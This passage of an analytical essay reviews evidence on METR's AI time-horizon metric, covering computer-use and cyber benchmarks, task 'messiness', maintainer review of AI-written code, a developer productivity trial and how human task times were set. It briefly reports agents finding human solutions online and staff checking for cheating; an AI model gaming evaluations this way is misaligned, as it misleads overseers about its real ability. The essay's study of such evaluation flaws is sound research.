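Errors in the human times matter too. If every estimate were half the true value, all the time horizons would be half as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. If METR overestimated the times for only the hardest questions, progress would look too fast. Kwa's times for a few dozen maths problems and his experience with interview questions are good enough to tell minutes from hours, but not to tell a doubling time of three months from one of four.

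The test also included few domains with short time horizons, and computer use is the only one that METR's written conclusions mention. METR therefore could not tell whether lagging domains tend to catch up or stagnate. It considers this question especially important for forecasts, because the last skills that AI acquires will determine when it can automate a whole job.

### Computer use since 2025

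AI models have since become much better at computer use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, compared with 47.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 72.4 percent for humans. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents scored over 85 percent by July 2026. Epoch AI had expected them to reach that level by the end of 2025.

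However, these tasks are short. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduced 108 longer tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the original median. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must find the right amount among messy receipts, look up orders in email and bank records, respond to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

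The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6 percent of these tasks, though it earned 54.8 percent of the available partial credit. The agents forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and failed to check their work. These errors were now a bigger problem than mouse control and coding. Completion fell almost to zero on the longest tasks, as the time-horizon model would predict. But agents also often failed tasks that people find easy, and the researchers conclude that progress "transfers only partially from horizon-based scaling laws".

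METR's shortcut, which assumes that every task has its benchmark's median length and that the slope is 0.6, allows a rough comparison with software. A score of 85 percent on the original OSWorld tasks corresponds to a time horizon of 15 to 20 minutes. That is about ten times the horizon for 42.5 percent, the best score when Epoch AI wrote its essay, which means the horizon doubled roughly every four months. The result on OSWorld 2.0 also corresponds to about 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, some 35 times as long.

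These estimates don't account for the spread of task lengths or the differences in grading, so they could easily be off by a factor of two or more. They suggest that time horizons on computer-use tasks have kept growing at about the pace METR found in 2025, and are still far shorter than those on software tasks.

### Other measurements in cybersecurity and maths

Several groups have applied METR's method to cybersecurity. METR's suite already includes some cybersecurity tasks, so these groups' results are more useful as an independent check on METR's trend than as evidence about unrelated work.

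An early attempt, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used five benchmarks and found that time horizons doubled about every five months and that the best models of the time had a horizon of about six minutes. The same author's later *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) lists some serious weaknesses in that work: the human times relied heavily on AI-generated estimates, each model had only one attempt per task, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

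Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a study of offensive cybersecurity with ten professional security experts. It found that AI models' time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study estimated that the best models had a time horizon of 3.2 hours, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

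The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own series of time-horizon estimates for cyber tasks. It uses the 80% time horizon, so its horizon lengths are not directly comparable with the 50% figures above. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for models since late 2024, and leaving out any one model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data.

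Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks are no longer hard enough. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Without this limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. Experts completed timed attempts at just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest.

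*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of maths and programming puzzles. The method gave a clear ranking of models, but the paper warns against treating the time horizons as universal constants, because they depend on which humans set the times, which problems are in the collection, and which attempts are available for each model.

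### Management, nursing and other jobs

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on ordinary jobs. They began with the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and kept those where GPT-4 judged that AI could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. They collected over 12,000 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then estimated how long the task takes and rated each answer. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

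The models succeeded 60 percent of the time, and the length of a task made little difference. A task ten times as long had only slightly lower odds of success, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.08 per doubling, far below METR's cut-off of 0.25. Results for some of the job families were:

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service (steepest slope) | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | 0.12 |
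| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 0.09 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 0.08 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | 0.02 (not significant) |

With slopes this flat, a time horizon means very little. The fitted curve for all 41 models crosses 50 percent at around 100 hours, but this does not show that models from 2024 and 2025 could reliably replace weeks of work. Near 50 percent, one more percentage point of success would lengthen the time horizon by 40 percent, compared with about 5 percent on METR's tasks, where the slope is 0.6. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months but point out that a nearly flat curve can produce a very short doubling time with almost no real progress. They prefer to track the success rate, which rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

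The type of job can't fully explain the difference from METR's results, because the slope was also shallow for computer and mathematical work. Errors in the workers' time estimates can't easily explain it either. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. They think a more important reason may be that their tasks are more open-ended than METR's, which have definite right answers.

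The format probably also matters. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model replied with a single text of up to 700 words. It did not have to open files, use software or recover from its own mistakes over many steps. The format can accommodate a manager's or nurse's written tasks, but it leaves out a nurse's physical care of patients and most of a manager's dealings with other people.

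## Tidy test tasks and messy real work

Each of METR's tasks is self-contained and comes with complete instructions, and a program checks whether the answer is right. Software engineers at a company, by contrast, have to deal with vague requests, colleagues, and code that other people will maintain for years. Critics suspect that a model with a one-hour time horizon on METR's tasks could do much less than an hour of this kind of work.

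METR raised the problem itself in the original paper, where Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgment about what a good result would be. No task involves other autonomous agents as partners or opponents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same unless the AI changes it.

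### The messiness score

The researchers read the failed attempts and noticed that AI agents struggled most when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function, and each test of a guess had a cost.

To measure such difficulties, Kwa and colleagues defined 16 "messiness" factors. They chose properties that they expected to make real work harder than their own tasks and to affect how well AI agents perform. These are eight of them:

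| Factor | When a task has it |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It represents or comes from a real piece of work, and nobody has simplified it |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak worker would have more than a 20 percent chance of doing permanent damage to their score in the first half of the work |
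| Dynamic environment | Things that matter for success change even if the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
| No means of checking | The agent has to do real work to find out whether its answer is right |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate with others or manage several processes at once |
| Implicit requirements | An answer can follow the written instructions and still be useless for its purpose |

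Two contractors and a researcher marked which of 16 messiness factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

They then compared the success rate on each HCAST task with the rate they would expect from its length alone. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling a task's length does on average. A task with a messiness score of 8 should therefore be about as hard for AI agents as a task of average messiness that is nearly 30 times as long.

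The relationship can't hold much beyond that range. If it did, a task with a score of 12 would have a success rate about 70 percentage points below that of an average task of the same length, and most models don't succeed 70 percent of the time on the average task. Kwa and colleagues call their straight line a rough approximation.

Success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, models gained about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign that progress on the messier group was slowing or leveling off. They could not look further back because models from before 2023 failed everything except the SWAA tasks.

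The researchers picked messiness factors that seemed to trouble the models of the time, so the measured effect of messiness may be too large, and the messiness score may be a worse guide to what later models find hard.

It is also difficult to guess what will make a task harder for an AI. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a collection of nested folders. METR made a messier version by giving the folders and files meaningless names and removing from the instructions any mention of which document contained the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50 percent of attempts instead of 34 percent. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

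### Witkin's case for a different headline

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. He credits METR with being open about how unrealistic its tasks are, but points to a chart of success rates on the messier half of the tasks, where no model got above 30 percent. He considers this half more realistic and sees a strong case for making its results METR's main finding. He adds that the work would have had much less impact if METR had publicized that chart instead. METR did not comment before the article appeared.

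The chart shows that the models of the time failed most of the messier tasks. However, messier tasks also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks are messy, so the chart combines the effects of messiness and length. A model with a one-hour time horizon and a typical slope would succeed on only about 23 percent of four-hour tasks, even if they were as tidy as the rest.

A success rate also depends on which tasks are in the set. If METR had added short, messy tasks, the 30 percent figure would have risen without any model improving. METR reports its results in hours partly to avoid this problem.

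The messier half of the tasks is not necessarily more realistic, because only one of the 16 messiness factors concerns where a task comes from. Limiting the number of guesses in a puzzle, for example, makes it messier but not obviously closer to a programmer's job. Still, Witkin could have made his point more strongly. No task in METR's suite scored above 8 for messiness, so the models might have done even worse on a typical real project.

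Even if real work is much harder for AI than METR's tasks, the trend could still be right. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. At the doubling time they assume, 218 days, AI would reach a time horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true time horizon were half as long, this would take about seven months longer, whereas if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

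The messiness data are therefore a good reason not to take METR's hours literally, but they don't show that progress is slower on messy work. Witkin also doubts the trend itself, mostly because of how METR timed the human participants. But AI's rapid improvement matters little to someone deciding today whether to give it a job if it still fails at most jobs of that kind.

The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, objects more to METR's choice of tasks than to its choice of headline. The tasks need little background knowledge, and an AI can solve them by editing text, which suits language models. Kwa and colleagues say they left images out of most HCAST tasks because current models are better with text. METR also limited the background knowledge needed so that people who were new to a task could attempt it fairly. The blogger thinks that, to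 find out when AI can automate programming jobs, METR should instead build tasks with as much context as a normal job and compare AI with people who already know that context.

### Code that works but isn't ready to use

METR has tested AI on issues from real software projects, starting with a few from its own code. One required adding simple comments to ten files. It took METR's staff less than five minutes and an outside contractor about an hour and a half. The AI models made about 30 attempts and failed every time.

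METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reported a larger test, which used 18 issues from two big open-source projects. Fifteen came from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a basic scaffold. METR first scored the attempts algorithmically, by running tests that the human developer had written for the finished code and the agent had not seen. METR's researchers then scored a sample holistically, by reading the work and judging whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. METR excluded several attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

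The agent's code passed all the tests in 38 percent of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. This is close to the 44 percent success rate that METR's time-horizon estimate implies on a 1.3-hour task for a model with a one-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6.

The researchers read one attempt at each of 15 issues, including four that had passed the tests. None was good enough for the project to accept as it stood. The most obvious defects were:

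| Defect | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three kinds of defect. In one case, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting emojis and other characters made of several parts. Its code passed all 26 tests, and METR's researchers judged that it did the same thing as the human version. But the agent had rewritten something that already existed elsewhere in the project, added unnecessary checks, and left out proper tests and documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

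The estimated average time to fix an attempt was 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for attempts that passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough.

The study is small, and METR warns against reading too much into it. Zero successes out of 15 could easily occur if the true success rate were 10 percent, and even a rate of 20 percent would be hard to rule out. METR's first chart of the results wrongly showed no uncertainty around zero, and METR replaced it the next day. Large open-source projects also have stricter standards than much other software. A more advanced scaffold or better instructions might eliminate some of the defects. However, METR had told the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, and about three-quarters of the agent's submissions still had formatting errors.

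### What the maintainers would accept

In the August study, METR's researchers had to guess what the projects would accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked people who maintain such projects. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and "merging" it means accepting it.

The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check each solution. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of these issues. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written them.

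Reviewers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so it would report a rate of 34 percent as 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass. Many of the rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but some broke other code or did not fix the original problem. Newer Anthropic models wrote better code than older ones, while GPT-5's code was weaker.

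METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of task length:

| Model | Time horizon with automatic tests | Time horizon with maintainer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

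For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automatic tests gave a time horizon more than six times as long. If time horizons double every seven months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR is confident that automatic tests greatly overstate the time horizon, but it is less sure of the exact figures because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

The study provides little evidence on whether the gap is growing. The share of solutions that passed the automatic tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the share maintainers would accept, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a much larger margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the estimate had the opposite sign. The time horizons didn't settle the question either, because their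 doubling times were extremely uncertain.

The results look better for AI than those from August, when none of the code was ready to use, but the SWE-bench tasks are much smaller. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in the August study. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a defect in 14 of the 15 August submissions. Four of the five models were also different, and three of those were newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

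The comparison was unfair to AI in one important way, because human developers usually get comments on their work and revise it, while the models had a single attempt. METR says the results do not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. Still, someone who reads a SWE-bench score of 60 percent as "resolves 60 percent of real issues" will overestimate what the model can do without feedback or better instructions.

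### Experienced developers with AI tools

METR's best-known evidence on usefulness comes from a 2025 experiment in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, according to the summary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that they had thought the tools were making them faster.

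At the time, the best models had time horizons of one to two hours on METR's tasks, and many of the developers' tasks were about that long. METR suspects that unfinished code helps explain the slowdown, since developers may have spent a lot of time bringing the AI's work up to their projects' standards.

METR's repair estimates suggest this is not the whole explanation. If a task takes 78 minutes from scratch and the AI's version takes 42 minutes to fix, using the AI's version should save about half an hour. The saving disappears only if the developer spends that half hour writing prompts, waiting and reading the AI's code. The repair estimates may also be too low, because the researchers made them by comparing the AI's code with the finished human solution, which a developer at work would not have.

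The slowdown may also no longer exist. METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but reported the following February that the data were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If these were the people who benefit most from it, the experiment would underestimate how much AI helps. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers had also begun to run several AI agents on different tasks at once, which made it unclear how much time each task took.

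METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Some people online claimed that the new experiment had found an 18 percent productivity boost. Bowley corrected them, because METR had said it could not get a reliable result.

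The 2025 experiment is good evidence that AI tools with high test scores did not make these developers faster at that time. It is weaker evidence about the time horizon, because it measured people who knew their code well and worked with an AI, while METR's metric concerns what an AI can do alone.

### Why gradable tasks flatter AI models

METR could write more realistic tasks, but Kwa doubts that this can remove the problem completely. In his note for METR, he argues that AI companies can train their models on anything a program can grade. In the method they use, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

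METR keeps most of its tasks private, which makes it harder for models to memorize the answers, but AI companies can still train on thousands of similar problems. To avoid overstating real-world ability at all, METR would have to write gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies use for training, which Kwa considers hard.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) similarly points out that METR's tasks are all automatically scorable, and that this is "a domain where RL works best". Scholl goes further in his related doubts about problems with known solutions, because he thinks such problems are also easier in themselves.

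Kwa also mentions that METR could end up with too many tasks of the kind that AI is about to master, because its researchers mainly write tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in a year or two.

If companies have come to rely more on training with gradable tasks, test results would improve faster than real ability, and METR's doubling time would be too short. Progress was similar on messier and tidier tasks, which is some evidence against this, but those tasks were still scored automatically and the data end in May 2025. The maintainers' reviews addressed the question more directly but could not settle it.

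METR leaves open how long the gap will last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made some progress on documentation and tests even when its work was incomplete, so these skills may be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. AI companies could also use language models to grade the quality of work that an ordinary program can't. If their grading is accurate enough, training could reduce the problems that maintainers complain about.

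### Where METR agrees with its critics

METR accepts that its time horizons overstate how much real work AI can do. On its results page, METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than economically valuable work, that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially under holistic scoring. METR has not accepted that AI is improving more slowly on messy work, and the evidence so far doesn't establish that it is.

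None of this changes METR's headline time-horizon estimate. The tasks in TH1.1 still have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR's staff review suspicious attempts, but only to catch cheating. A solution that passes the tests without cheating counts as a full success, even if it is badly written.

METR could not easily correct its time horizons with a fixed discount, because the gap varied by model. In the maintainer study, the time horizon from automatic tests was twice as long as the one from maintainer review for the oldest model and about 20 times as long for GPT-5. Those ratios come from small changes to three Python projects, so they may not apply to METR's longer tasks. They may also be out of date, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study and METR's *Notes* page lists no repeat with later models.

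## How the human task times were set

Every time horizon depends on the lengths METR assigned to its tasks. If the people METR timed were slow, the tasks look longer and AI models look more capable than they are. If METR's averages leave out the slowest people, the tasks look too short. Critics have made both complaints, and METR accepts part of each.

### Who did the tasks

METR calls a timed human attempt at a task a baseline, and the person who makes it a baseliner. For the TH1 tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, which add up to 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the very short SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench. (An appendix counts the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts, on HCAST alone.)

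The baseliners worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to the 2025 HCAST paper by David Rein and colleagues, which Witkin quotes, METR found the baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and 140 of them made 563 attempts, or about four each.

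The people timed on the tasks earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. Whoever completed it fastest received a bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

On HCAST, people worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and threw out attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. On RE-Bench, METR let people use AI, so the average human score that a model has to match may be higher than it would have been without AI.

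METR staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. The timer covered only reading the question and answering it. Three or four people answered each question, and METR dropped five of its 71 draft tasks because more than one person got them wrong.

### From attempts to a task length

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the completion times in successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If a third person works for six hours and gives up, METR ignores that attempt.

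Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did. In his note for METR, Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25 percent higher.

When METR has no successful baseline for a task, it estimates the task's length. At least one person had completed each TH1 task, but often that person was a METR employee or worked under looser conditions, so METR did not count the attempt as a baseline. METR bases its estimates on these attempts and on the lengths of similar tasks.

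In TH1, 21 tasks had estimated lengths, about an eighth of the total. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this share has grown to 29 percent in TH1.1, with the estimates coming from an expert. They also report that METR typically has about four human attempts per task in TH1.1.

### Reasons to think the times are too long

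Witkin objects strongly to the hourly pay, because baseliners earned more the longer they took. Only the fastest person on each task won the speed bonus, so he thinks it made financial sense for the average baseliner to go slowly. Suppose a baseliner earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people three hours on average, with a $120 bonus for completing it and another $240 for being the fastest. If they have no hope of being the fastest, they can earn an extra $80 by taking an extra hour.

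But that person could also finish and spend the hour on a new task, which pays the same wage and offers another bonus. Going slowly is more profitable only if no other suitable task is available. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that the pay encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. This would lower the success rate but would not lengthen the successful attempts. Witkin doesn't measure how much the pay slowed anyone down, so the size of that slowdown is unknown.

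He also argues that about three people per task, recruited from one social network, can't represent software engineers in general, let alone humans. This is a fair objection to describing METR's task lengths as how long "humans" take, but it doesn't show that the times are too long. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the times too short. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

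Witkin's point that the baseliners were new to their tasks is stronger. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that baseliners had little or no experience with the tasks and sometimes received ones that only loosely matched their expertise. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Overall, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection.

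METR also compared baseliners with people who already knew the code. For the issues from its own code, it timed both the staff who maintained the project and outside contractors. It has times from both groups for four tasks:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| Correct the weights in METR's resampling procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 |
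| One half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 |

The contractor's solution to the second task still needed changes before METR could accept it, so the real gap there was probably larger. Contractors often didn't know the tools the project used.

Witkin concludes that METR's task lengths are inflated, possibly by a lot. If a typical baseliner needs five hours for a task and an engineer with the right expertise needs only one, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how well an AI that completes it could replace the engineer.

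However, the ratios of 5 to 18 may be unusually high. In their paper, Kwa and colleagues accept that the baseliners' lack of context may have lengthened the measured times. They say they reduced this problem somewhat by designing their tasks to need little background knowledge, but they did not design the issues from METR's own project that way. Three of the four issues also took a maintainer only five minutes, and someone new to the project must spend much longer than that just learning how it works.

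A small check on SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates are for an engineer who knows the code, supports the same conclusion. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, and two to three hours on each of two issues estimated at one to four hours. Six issues are weak evidence, but they suggest that unfamiliarity with the code lengthens short tasks by a much larger proportion than long ones. Witkin, by contrast, thinks experts would shorten the long tasks most, because very short tasks can't get much shorter.

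METR's main reply, given on its results page, is that a two-hour task is best understood as one that someone with little or no context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could do in two hours. It admits that its figures "likely overestimate" how long experts take, because professionals usually know much more about their own work than the baseliners knew about the tasks.

Some evidence suggests that the contractors' times are the right comparison for AI. METR ran three models on the issues from its own project, and their success rates were roughly what their time horizons predicted when METR used the contractors' times. The models did worse than predicted when it used the maintainers' times. An AI agent that starts a task without background knowledge is in much the same position as a contractor.

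So Witkin is right that an AI with a five-hour time horizon can't be expected to do five hours of an experienced employee's work, and METR now agrees. His stronger claim, that the human task times are too noisy to be useful, depends on how large the errors are.

### Reasons to think the times are too short

By contrast, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) argues that METR's method makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Baseliners could give up on a task if they were making no progress, and METR mostly stopped them after about eight hours. METR averages only the successful attempts, so the slowest people are left out.

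To illustrate, abstractapplic imagines two tasks. One takes people between 1 and 10 hours and the other between 1 and 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. If everyone stops at 8 hours, the successful attempts on both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so their geometric mean is about 4 hours. Without the cut-off, it would be about 4.8 hours for the first task and 39 hours for the second.

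METR would often notice a problem with the second task. Only 7 percent of people would finish it within eight hours, so four baseliners would all fail about 75 percent of the time, and METR would then have to use an estimate. The bias is most likely to go unnoticed on tasks that perhaps a third of people finish in time.

Kwa and colleagues discuss the same bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks, where baseliners often succeeded less than half the time. They are less confident in the lengths assigned to those tasks. If the lengths are too short, METR is underestimating the models.

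METR left out failed attempts partly because it couldn't afford a proper analysis, which would need enough baselines to track how each task's success rate rises as people get more time. It also thought that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. Some lacked the necessary expertise, and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they got bored or were interrupted.

Kwa mentions an alternative called survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for data in which some waiting times are cut short. It would treat a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. Kwa says this would increase METR's task lengths. It would also count a bored person's early exit as evidence about the task, which METR wanted to avoid. Kwa considers the choice a judgment call and thinks consistency matters most.

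Under these conventions, the task lengths METR uses to calculate time horizons are roughly how long skilled newcomers take when they finish. An experienced employee would usually need less time, and the average newcomer would need more if made to continue until the task was done.

### Tasks that nobody completed under test conditions

The estimated lengths worry abstractapplic much more than the measured ones. No baseliner completed the task that abstractapplic wrote for HCAST, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester, who tried out the task. METR had asked abstractapplic to recruit the playtester, and it paid both of them more if the reported hours were higher. Although abstractapplic says they were both honest, other contributors had the same incentive to exaggerate. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

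When abstractapplic repeated METR's analysis without the tasks with estimated times, the trend hardly changed, possibly because models at the time failed almost all of these tasks. It therefore made little difference whether METR listed one at 10 hours or 18. But abstractapplic warned that errors in the estimates could matter for more capable models if METR did not collect more baselines.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, and TH1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR released TH1.1, it noted that only five of these tasks had measured human times. The other 26 lengths are estimates. In TH1, six of the 14 tasks in this range had measured times, so METR added long tasks without adding baselines for them. METR doesn't say which five tasks have measured times, but TH1.1 contains five RE-Bench tasks, all listed at eight hours. If these are the same five, METR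 has no measured time for any task longer than eight hours.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, wrote in a forum comment that he is surprised critics don't discuss this more. He calls it one of the most straightforward limitations of the metric and expects it to matter more as tasks get longer and harder to baseline. Kwa passes on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort METR's picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

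Cost is the main obstacle to baselining every task. Kwa replied to abstractapplic that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining, not counting the software for it or payments to task writers. He wished METR had baselines for every task but did not expect to get them.

### The baseliners' own time horizon

METR can calculate a time horizon for people in the same way as for AI models, by fitting a curve to the baseliners' success rates. The result is about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people to work for up to eight hours per task.

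Kwa and colleagues think this is far too low. They think many people failed because they gave up, guessed, or had a task outside their expertise, not because the task was beyond a competent professional. Rein and colleagues point out that people at work mostly choose tasks they are confident they can finish.

The success-only rule probably lowers the figure as well. If ten people try a task, two finish it in an hour, and the other eight give up, METR records a one-hour task with a 20 percent success rate. If the other eight had kept going, the task's recorded length and success rate would both have been higher.

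*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives more weight to the baseliners' failures. It mainly argues that METR measures models against a fixed 50 percent success rate, even though people also fail more often as tasks get longer. On METR's curve, the baseliners succeed on 50 percent of 98-minute tasks and only about 22 percent of 16-hour tasks. An AI could therefore do better than the baseliners at every task length and still have a modest time horizon.

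The essay proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the baseliners. This is the length at which the two fitted curves cross. If h and β are the model's time horizon and slope, and H and B are those of the baseliners, the crossing point t satisfies

log₂ t = (β log₂ h − B log₂ H) / (β − B).

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes, longer than the baseliners' 98 minutes. But its success rate fell faster than theirs as tasks got longer, so the baseliners did better on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. By this measure, the best models' results doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's time horizon over the same period.

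The measure then broke down for Claude Opus 4.5. Its slope of 0.40 was almost the same as the baseliners' 0.38, so the denominator was close to zero and the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking this number literally and shows how much it depends on the baseliners. If they had succeeded on 50 percent of 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, the curves would have crossed at 36 minutes.

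A model can also get a flatter curve by failing some easy tasks, and here a flatter curve moves the crossing point further away. One commenter suspected this had happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which seemed to do surprisingly badly on some tasks much shorter than its time horizon.

The essay is right that METR's 50 percent bar doesn't represent human performance, and that current models beat METR's baseliners on many of its tasks. But the baseliners' failure rate depends not only on their ability but also on their patience and how METR paid them. Both METR and the essay conclude that a good comparison with people would need better baselines.

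### How large the errors are

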